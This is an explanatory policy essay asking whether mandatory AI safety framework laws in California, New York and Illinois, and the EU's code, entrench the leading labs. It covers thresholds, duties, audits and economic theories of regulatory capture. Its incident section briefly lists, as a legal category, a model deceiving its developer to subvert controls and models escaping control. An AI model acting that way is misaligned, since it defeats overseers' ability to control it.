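# Regulatory moats: whether mandatory safety frameworks favour established frontier AI labs

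## What the safety framework laws require and whom they cover

A regulatory moat is a competitive advantage that established firms gain when a rule makes it costlier for others to enter the market or catch up. The term often comes up in arguments over artificial intelligence because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A safety framework explains how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Several leading companies had written one before any law required it. Critics say the laws protect those companies from competition. Defenders answer that the laws apply to the leading companies and not to newcomers, and a third group thinks the leaders gain by shaping the rules.

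Safety framework laws require every large developer to publish a document that some of them already publish. If two companies have the same revenue but only one has a published framework, a team that tests models for dangerous abilities and lawyers who know the document well, that company has some editing to do. The other must hire people and set up tests before it can honestly write a framework. A rival that is still small, however, may have few or no obligations, in which case the law costs the leader more. Who gains therefore depends largely on what the statutes require and which companies they cover.

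The argument uses three terms from economics. A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells. A sunk cost is money a firm has already spent and cannot recover. A barrier to entry is anything that makes it hard or expensive for a new firm to start competing in a market. Writing a framework is largely a fixed cost, because the document need not grow with the number of customers. For a lab that wrote its framework years ago, much of that cost is also sunk. Whether the cost is a barrier to entry depends on how large it is compared with the other costs of training a leading model.

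### Frameworks before the laws

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before governments and AI companies met in Seoul for a summit on AI safety. Leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine approaches to governing frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to define the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to build or release a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. No regulator could fine a company for breaking the promise, but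 Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks by the end of February 2025, and xAI released a draft. Magic, a small start-up that builds coding models, had also published its own policy in July 2024.

A typical framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer identifies an ability that would be dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a pathogen, and sets a threshold for it. It then chooses tests that should show whether a model has crossed the threshold, and runs them at set points during development and before release. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must apply the safeguards specified in the framework before going further. These might be filters on the model's answers or tighter security around its weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy it. Most frameworks also assign responsibility for the final decision.

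California's legislators knew that they were writing existing practice into law. One of the opening findings of SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, describes the major developers' voluntary frameworks as an "industry best practice" and adds that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's database of AI laws, 2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the finding almost word for word.

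Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding California bill, in September 2024. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, recall that the bill's critics objected to new liability for harms, a requirement that developers build a shutdown capability into their models, and identity checks on cloud computing customers. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the bills closest to what industry already did became law and the most demanding ones stalled.

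### The two size thresholds

The three state acts use the same definitions. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or has started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, and developers use it to measure training compute. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer, with the heaviest duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from outside AI, such as advertising, counts towards the total, so a small frontier developer inside a rich corporate group is classed as large.

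New York adopted this definition when it amended its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and signed the revisions on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill had defined large developers by compute. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment substituted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Some summaries still give other figures. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, gives New York a $100 million compute-cost test and a casualty threshold of 100 people,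 but the amended act contains neither.

The compute threshold covered very few companies at first. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, though they expected other major labs to cross it soon. The latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below it, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. California's legislators deliberately accepted such gaps. In the law's findings, they gave their aim as "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and acknowledged that such companies may one day need a separate law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions.

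### Duties of all frontier developers and of large ones

A frontier developer below the revenue line has a short list of duties. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A company that already puts these facts in a model card, the descriptive document that commonly accompanies a release, has complied. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The definition of an incident is narrow:

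- death or injury that results from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. No frontier developer may make materially false statements about these risks. California and Illinois, but not New York, also bar frontier developers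 from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger.

Large frontier developers must do all of this and also have a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets and tests its risk thresholds, secures unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and handles risks from models used only by its own staff. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

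None of the acts sets a minimum standard for the quality of a framework. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, California does not specify standards or methods, but a company must follow the methods it writes down. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly mandates particular tests. A newly covered company could therefore probably comply with a fairly undetailed framework, while a lab with a detailed one has given the attorney general more commitments to check.

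In all three states, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the penalties matter more to the question of moats than their size suggests. California's statute requires every frontier developer to report incidents and reserves only the fine for large ones, though Singer and Phillips-Robins describe reporting as a duty of large developers. A start-up that trains a model above the compute threshold and skips its transparency report has broken the law, but the attorney general cannot seek a fine from it under that clause. For a large frontier developer, the maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the minimum revenue at which a company counts as large.

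| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties under the AI Act from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Compute line | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
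| Revenue line for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow it | Large developers publish and follow it | Large developers publish and follow it | Signatories send it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where necessary |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers; more detail from large ones | All frontier developers; more detail from large ones | All frontier developers; more detail from large ones | Report to the AI Office |
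| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Third-party audit | None | None | Every year, large developers only | No compliance audit; outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Filing and fee | None | Large developers, every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Large developers, every year, plus a share of the state's costs | None |
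| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The filing rules in New York and Illinois come closest to a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its fee. The penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contacts, not the model's safety. Both acts divide the state's costs among large frontier developers pro rata, but neither fee clause specifies the basis for the division. If the states divide the costs equally, a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue will pay as much as Google. New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of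 Financial Services, could settle the basis through its rulemaking power. According to Morrison Foerster, that power also lets the office add reporting and publication requirements, so developers' duties in New York may grow without a new statute.

A company that already complies with one state's law has little more to do to comply with the next state's, except for the audit that Illinois requires. In its client note *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects programs built for California and New York to satisfy most of the Illinois act with "only modest adjustments".

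### Third-party audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires a third-party audit, a check by an outside body on whether a developer follows its own framework or the law. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require that they stay on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The audit covers compliance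 and does not have to include testing a model, so a company that fully follows a weak framework could pass.

California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030. The California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis explains that the delay would give a young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed the clause before passing the bill.

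The amended New York act does not require large frontier developers to hire third parties to assess risk. It requires them to describe how they use third parties for this purpose and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a given model. Accounts disagree about when an earlier audit requirement was dropped. CSIS reports that it was removed from the text that Hochul signed, but MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* had reported it gone by June 2025, when other reports on the bill still listed it. The act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, evidently also reads the amended act as not requiring outside assessment. In May 2026 he introduced a separate bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), to add a yearly check by an outside verifier, who would need state accreditation from 2029. The bill went to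 committee the same day, and FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) showed no further movement by late July.

### The European Union's lower line

The EU's AI Act has no revenue test and covers smaller developers than the American laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate models below that line. A company with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties under the three state acts, but in Europe it has the same basic duties as Google: to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act's preamble does call for simpler ways for small companies to comply.

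The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to write a framework much like the American ones and apply it to each model. A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act another way. CSIS notes that the EU regime also covers more kinds of harm than any of the state laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is roughly fifteen times what California can seek for one violation.

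### Who has published a framework

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a regular assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute found that the documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. All five companies had at least a draft framework before SB 53 passed, so the law's first year added no company to this list.

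At least one lab has separated its legally required framework from its voluntary one. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The website TensorFeed, a weaker source, reports that OpenAI did the same in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework. Having two documents lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in one it can revise freely and limit the statutory one to what it is prepared to defend to an attorney general.

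California does not keep a register of the developers its law covers, so compiling a complete list means searching company websites and guessing at training compute. New York and Illinois will publish the names of the large frontier developers that file disclosure statements, a duty that begins in both states in January 2027.

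## The case that the laws protect established labs

Within weeks of Newsom signing SB 53, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

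By August 2026 Sacks had left that post but was still making the charge. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, summarises it for Fortune as the claim that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and that the rules then eliminate start-ups and open-source models. Sacks now also objected to the idea of a federal AI agency. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans get their driving licences, and predicted that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval".

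Vice President JD Vance had made the point more broadly at the Paris summit in February 2025, telling delegates that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". He also promised laws that keep "big tech" and "little tech" on a level playing field, and complained about what Europe's privacy rules cost smaller firms (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, quotes Vance's advice that when "a massive incumbent comes to us, asking us for safety regulations", officials should ask whether the public or the incumbent will benefit. Harrison, a partner at the venture capital firm Contrary, thinks that each large company's view of AI safety follows from how it makes money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing and had put billions into closed models. Meta gave its Llama models away because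 it mainly wanted better AI inside its own apps.

In September 2026, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the technology company Palantir, objected to people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI funding outside groups that campaign for stronger regulation. He said he did not want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy" (Brock, 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*). Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, which sells language models to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries, responded to the debate the same month in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but writes that the dispute is "over who writes them", and he calls the largest labs "a cartel by any other name".

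Most of these people have something to gain from lighter rules. Harrison's firm funds start-ups, and Gomez competes with the labs he criticises. Lonsdale is harder to dismiss on those grounds because he owns a small stake in Anthropic, which would be worth more if the laws protected the company from competitors.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes the most systematic version of this case. Combined with the other versions, it forms a serious argument. The leading labs face rivals that keep catching up and customers who pay less each year for the same quality. They already employ safety teams and policy lawyers, so a law that requires such teams costs them little, while a company without one must pay for a whole team. Legislators are willing to pass the law because the public is worried about AI, and they depend on the labs to explain the technology. The office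 set up to enforce the law can then add duties, as New York's new office has the power to do.

The critics object to different rules, though. Sacks's 2025 post was about state laws, and R Street names bills in California, New York and Illinois. Sacks later complained about a federal agency that would test models before release. Lonsdale and Gomez were reacting to calls for leading companies to slow down, which the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all made within a month. Gomez objects that the labs want to "bend competition rules" and dictate terms to everyone else. An argument against a licence or an agreed slowdown may not apply to a duty to publish a document and follow it.

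### Why an industry might want regulation

"The Theory of Economic Regulation", a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, is the best-known account of why companies welcome rules. Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Readers have linked the article with the phrase "regulatory capture" ever since, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase does not appear in it.

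Stigler's reasoning starts from the fact that a government can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, such as keeping new firms out. To get this help, somebody has to lobby, pay for campaigns and find jobs for politicians who leave office. Every firm in the industry benefits whether or not it helped, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. According to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a small group overcomes this temptation more easily than a large one. Politicians side with the producers because a few producers each stand to gain a lot, while millions of consumers each lose only a little, know little about the matter and are not organised.

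Frontier AI fits this description well. Only a few companies are involved, and R Street points out that the big ones have already organised themselves politically. The people with most to lose from a barrier to entry include future founders, who have no lobbyists. The labs also understand their models far better than legislators do. R Street worries that they can use this advantage to influence technical details, such as the definition of a regulated developer, so that the burden falls on other firms.

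Stigler's thesis is too strong as a general law of politics. One ProMarket essay puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article, and another argues that in nearly every case it matters a great deal whether regulators believe a rule will do good. The thesis is a reason to scrutinize a law that an industry supports, but it cannot establish how SB 53 affects competition.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, makes a milder argument that does not depend on regulatory capture. He argues that a rule can be worth having and still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relates his examples of drug approval and banking. American companies must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and an established manufacturer can bear the expense far more easily than a small innovator. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks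 safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Critics of the framework laws can defend this argument more easily, because they need only show that the costs are heavier for companies trying to catch up, not that Anthropic meant to hurt anyone.

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how sincere campaigners and self-interested firms can end up supporting the same rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the ban because it shut the legal shops for a day. The two groups did not need to meet or even like each other.

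R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading labs as the bootleggers. It says that many of the advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and that people in an industry may share their concerns. Under this theory, sincerity does not change the outcome, because a lab whose staff fear their own technology could still profit from a rule that shuts out competitors.

The Sunday ban helped bootleggers because it closed their competitors' shops and did not affect their own trade, which was already illegal. The framework laws, however, put their heaviest duties on the supposed bootleggers and exempt most of the small competitors. The analogy holds only if the laws still burden those competitors more.

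### How raising rivals' costs can pay

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, described how a firm can profit from a cost that it also bears. They were writing about antitrust law, which had mostly focused on predatory pricing, where a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Predatory pricing is expensive because the firm with the most customers loses money on the most sales. Raising rivals' costs can be cheaper. An article on non-price predation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, acknowledges that a firm using such methods does not always lose more than its rivals do. Salop and Scheffman add that the strategy can be profitable even if no rival leaves the market, because high-cost firms are easier to compete against than low-cost ones.

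Scheffman, in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, uses "raising rivals' costs" to mean "non-price predation or vertical conduct that injures rivals". Vertical conduct is a firm's dealings with its suppliers and distributors. Lobbying for a costly rule would be non-price predation if a firm did it to burden competitors.

Under Salop and Scheffman's condition, a dominant firm gains when the market price rises by more than the firm's average cost does. Its profit is the number of units it sells multiplied by the difference between the price and its average cost per unit, so if sales stay the same, profit rises when that difference grows.

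A hypothetical lab has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and its average cost is $15 per subscriber, so it makes $5 million a month. A new rule adds 10 cents to that average cost. If the rule costs rivals more, and the market price rises by 50 cents as a result, the lab's monthly profit rises to $5.4 million. If the price does not change, its profit falls to $4.9 million.

Whether prices rise depends on what kind of cost the rule creates. Competing firms set prices largely according to the cost of serving one more customer, so a tax on every query would raise prices. Writing a safety framework is largely a fixed cost, which gives a rival no immediate reason to charge more. A fixed cost raises prices mainly by driving some competitors out of the market or keeping others from entering. The main question about framework laws is therefore whether they deter entry.

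### When a compliance cost keeps a company out

Suppose that it costs a company K to reach the frontier, counting chips, electricity, data and researchers, and that it costs F to comply with a framework law. The company expects to earn P if it enters, before it subtracts either cost. Without the law, it enters if P is greater than K. With the law, P must be greater than K + F. The law therefore keeps the company out only if

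K < P < K + F.

If P is below K, the company would have stayed out anyway. If P is above K + F, it enters, pays for compliance and makes a somewhat smaller profit.

This range is F wide, and its importance depends on how large F is compared with K. The figures below are invented and assume that the expected earnings of companies that would otherwise enter are spread evenly between K and twice K, so the law keeps out a fraction F/K of them.

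| Cost of entry (K) | Compliance cost (F) | Expected earnings at which the law keeps a company out | Share of would-be entrants the law keeps out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $10 million | $20 million to $30 million | 50% |
| $200 million | $10 million | $200 million to $210 million | 5% |
| $2 billion | $10 million | $2 billion to $2.01 billion | 0.5% |

The same $10 million cost keeps firms out of an industry that is cheap to enter but hardly matters where entry is expensive. In the last row, it is also much smaller than the likely error in the forecast, because nobody planning to spend $2 billion on a new kind of product knows the return to within half a percent.

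An established lab may already have spent s on the staff, tests, documents and procedures it uses to meet the rule. The law then costs it only F − s. If F is $10 million and s is $8 million, the lab pays another $2 million, while a newcomer pays the full $10 million. Critics usually have this gap in mind when they call the laws a moat.

But s does not affect the newcomer's decision. A company that stays out because of a $10 million compliance cost would do so whether the lab itself had to pay $2 million or $10 million. The lab's earlier spending helps explain why it might support the law, since it would benefit overall if weaker competition were worth more than $2 million to it. Whether competition becomes weaker depends on F, K and P, and on whether the law applies to the newcomer at all.

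If the law does not apply to a company, its compliance cost F is zero and cannot keep it out of the market, whatever it would earn. A start-up above the compute threshold but below the revenue line has only the short list of duties, so its F is small but not zero. It faces the full cost only after its revenue passes that line. An investor deciding today would discount that cost, because it is some years away and comes only if the company succeeds.

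The simple model leaves out some constraints that support the critics' case. An entrant may have raised a fixed sum that it cannot easily add to, so money for lawyers comes out of the budget for chips. Its few senior researchers' time may be even scarcer. A company with thirty employees that has to put two of them on compliance loses the other work they would have done, in addition to paying their salaries.

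The argument also leaves out points that favour the laws' defenders. The leading labs' frameworks are public, so a latecomer can study them before writing its own, and its compliance cost, F, should be lower than what the first labs paid. Some newcomers would have written a framework without a law, as Magic did in 2024, so for them the law adds only the cost of whatever it requires beyond that. Established labs also cannot pay all their compliance costs in advance, because each yearly audit in Illinois will bring a new fee.

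### Delay, uncertainty and borrowed standards

Paperwork may be the smallest part of a safety law's effect on newcomers. The law can also reduce what they expect to earn by making them wait, leaving them unsure of their duties, or changing what customers and investors ask for.

Delay may be the largest of these. A company that spends $30 million a month on staff and rented chips would spend $90 million during a three-month wait for permission to release its first model, nine times the compliance cost in the table. If entry costs $2 billion, adding this delay raises the share of would-be entrants that the law keeps out from 0.5% to 5%. The model would also be three months older when it reached the market and would have to compete with newer ones. An established lab facing the same wait can keep selling its previous model, while a first-time developer has nothing else to sell.

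Sacks's warning about queues is the critics' strongest argument, but it applies to laws that require approval before release, and none of the three state acts requires it. The closest requirement is the disclosure statement that large frontier developers will have to file in New York and Illinois, which does not cover a model's safety. Under the present laws, delay comes mainly from the tests that a company has promised in its own framework.

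Uncertainty matters more under the state acts. A company near the compute threshold has to work out which training runs count and, once over it, decide what makes a risk "foreseeable and material". A large lab has lawyers who do this all year, while a small company must pay an outside firm or guess. The rules may also change before a newcomer is large enough for them to apply. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that it will face duties costing $50 million by the time it has a competitive model. If it is risk-neutral, it should plan for a cost of $15 million even if it owes nothing today, and a cautious investor would allow for more.

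A statute can also reduce uncertainty. A company may be better off under one settled law than facing several unpredictable bills, and the near-identical definitions in the three states reduce uncertainty further. The effect on newcomers depends on what regulation they would otherwise have expected.

Customers and investors can also impose a rule on companies that the law exempts. A bank that buys AI services might see that its largest suppliers all have a safety framework, and then ask every supplier for one. An investor's lawyers might add the same item to their checklist. The exempt start-up then has to bear the cost of writing a framework or lose the deal, although no statute requires it to have one.

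Large AI companies are helping to write standards that others may have to follow. In October 2026 the White House and several leading labs released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path toward a self-regulation standard. That summer, AI executives had asked the G7 governments to share some oversight duties with the companies through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises governments to accept if they and civil society also take part. Neither example involves a buyer turning away a small supplier, so this way of favouring large labs remains plausible but undocumented. It would also work to some extent without any law, since a bank could have asked its suppliers for a voluntary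 framework before SB 53.

Gomez offers two precedents for standards that protect insiders. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold. By Gomez's account, it gave official status to three rating firms and never published criteria for other firms to qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three firms with that status, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In Europe, car manufacturers won an exemption from competition law in 1985 after arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed control over who could sell and service them.

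The rating agencies are a warning about official gatekeepers, but they fit only part of the AI debate, because the barrier protected rating firms from other rating firms. The closest counterpart in AI would be a rule that only state-approved bodies may check developers, such as the accreditation requirement that the New York bill would impose from 2029. A badly run accreditation scheme could leave a few auditors with the whole market, and developers would then pay high fees. Those fees would most burden the developers with the least money, if the audit requirement applied to them. The car exemption is closer to what Gomez fears from the labs themselves, but none of the three framework laws exempts anyone from competition law.

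### From a low cost for the labs to a barrier for others

The laws probably cost the leading labs little, since those labs already had most of what the laws require. Critics often conclude from this that the laws keep others out, but that conclusion needs more support.

A rule can be cheap for a lab either because the lab has already done most of the work or because the rule requires little work. Suppose a lab spends $2 million to comply. Full compliance might cost $100 million, of which the lab had already spent $98 million, or it might cost only $2 million, with the lab starting from nothing. Only the first case is likely to worry a newcomer. Telling the two apart requires finding out what a company with no safety staff and no framework would pay.

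Even a real cost advantage may not affect competition much. Kahn replies to Sacks by pointing to restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety and labour rules easier to meet than a family business does, and they have more lobbying power, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison favours regulation, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and a market with room for thousands of firms can lose some without much harm. But it does show that a compliance advantage can exist for decades without closing a market.

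A Cato Institute article on exclusion in antitrust law sets a two-part test. Conduct creates or enhances market power if it raises rivals' costs and gives the firm behind it power over price. Critics of the framework laws concentrate on the first part. To meet the second, they would have to show that the companies left in the market could charge more because of the laws.

R Street's own evidence makes that difficult. It cites research in which the lead at the technological frontier has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023. This competition explains why a leading lab might want protection, but it also suggests that keeping out one more newcomer would provide little, because more than a dozen companies would still be competing for the same customers. To raise prices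 noticeably, a law would have to weaken companies already close to the frontier. Those companies have already spent most of K and cannot get it back, so they would leave only if complying cost more than everything they still expected to earn.

R Street names DeepSeek as the challenger, but in the autumn of 2025 the company's models were still too small for SB 53 to impose any requirements on it.

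## The case that the laws burden established labs and spare newcomers

Defenders of SB 53 argue that a legislature trying to protect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from competition would have had little reason to exempt most start-ups and give those three companies the heaviest duties.

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. While it awaited Newsom's decision, his office said in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that the bill turned the leading developers' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". The release quotes several founders who supported the bill, but those who describe their companies sell tools built around AI, so their support is little evidence of how the bill would affect a company that wants to train a frontier model. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers,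 which would directly lower the cost of entry if it were large enough.

Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, saying that start-ups and smaller companies "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens" (Anthropic, 2025). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the public broadcaster KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

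Amodei gave a fuller defence in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn reports that Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture there. In a reply to Baker on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic designs its proposals to hold back the leading companies, including itself, and to give "smaller competitors" an advantage. He cited SB 53's exemption for companies below the revenue threshold. He added that Anthropic wants federal testing to be more rigorous for frontier models than for those behind them, and would want any agreed slowdown to restrain the best models while others catch up. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he conceded that AI tends to concentrate power but blamed scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers put more resources into them. On this argument, the cost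 of reaching the frontier keeps companies out, and regulation adds little to it.

Amodei overstated the exemption when he wrote that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below its revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* more accurately describes heavier obligations for larger firms. The foundation is a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, so its praise for the law's narrow scope is better evidence for the law's defenders than Anthropic's account.

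In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei also argued that harming start-ups "makes no sense for us", because Anthropic works with tens of thousands of them and they are among its most important customers. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic wants fewer start-ups in general, but the argument does not apply to a start-up that trains its own frontier model and competes for those customers.

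### How a common duty could end a race

In its endorsement, Anthropic explains what it means by a level playing field. It argues that without a law, competition could push labs to "dial back" their safety work and publish less about it.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Two leading labs each spend $20 million a year on safety work that customers cannot easily see. A lab that drops the work saves that money and, by releasing models sooner, takes $30 million in profit from a rival that continues it. Each lab that drops the work also makes an industry-wide scandal or accident more likely, at an expected cost of $25 million to both labs. The table gives the change in the first lab's yearly profit.

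| | Rival keeps its safety work | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| First lab keeps its safety work | $0 | −$55 million |
| First lab drops it | +$25 million | −$30 million |

The first lab earns $25 million more by dropping the work, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both drop the work, and each ends up $30 million worse off than if both had kept it. A duty on both labs to do the work, with a penalty above $25 million, would remove the incentive to drop it and leave both richer.

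If accidents hurt only the public, however, both labs would earn $20 million more if neither did the work, so the duty would only cost them money. Whether a lab should welcome the law thus depends partly on how much of the harm it expects to bear itself.

The state acts provide only part of this remedy. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far below the $25 million gain in the example, so bad publicity, lost customers or repeated fines would have to make up the difference. The law makes it harder to cut safety work quietly, but a large developer may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and gives a justification.

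A "level playing field" can mean that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have to publish a framework and keep to it. It can also mean that a thirty-person start-up has the same duties as Google, which is what critics have most reason to fear. The state acts give the leading labs the same duties and are designed to favour entrants.

Exempting newcomers leaves labs under some pressure to cut safety work, because they can still lose business to an exempt competitor that skips it. This hardly matters while exempt companies are far behind. When one gets close, the leaders are again tempted to cut safety work, and they have a reason to ask for wider coverage. In its endorsement, Anthropic called the compute threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models. It also asked for more detailed disclosure and for regulators who can update the rules. These changes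 might well improve safety, but they could also add to newcomers' obligations.

### Why lighter rules for small firms can be efficient

Economists call lighter requirements for smaller firms regulatory tiering. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) showed that when large firms have lower compliance costs per unit, a tiered rule can make someone better off and nobody worse off than under a uniform rule.

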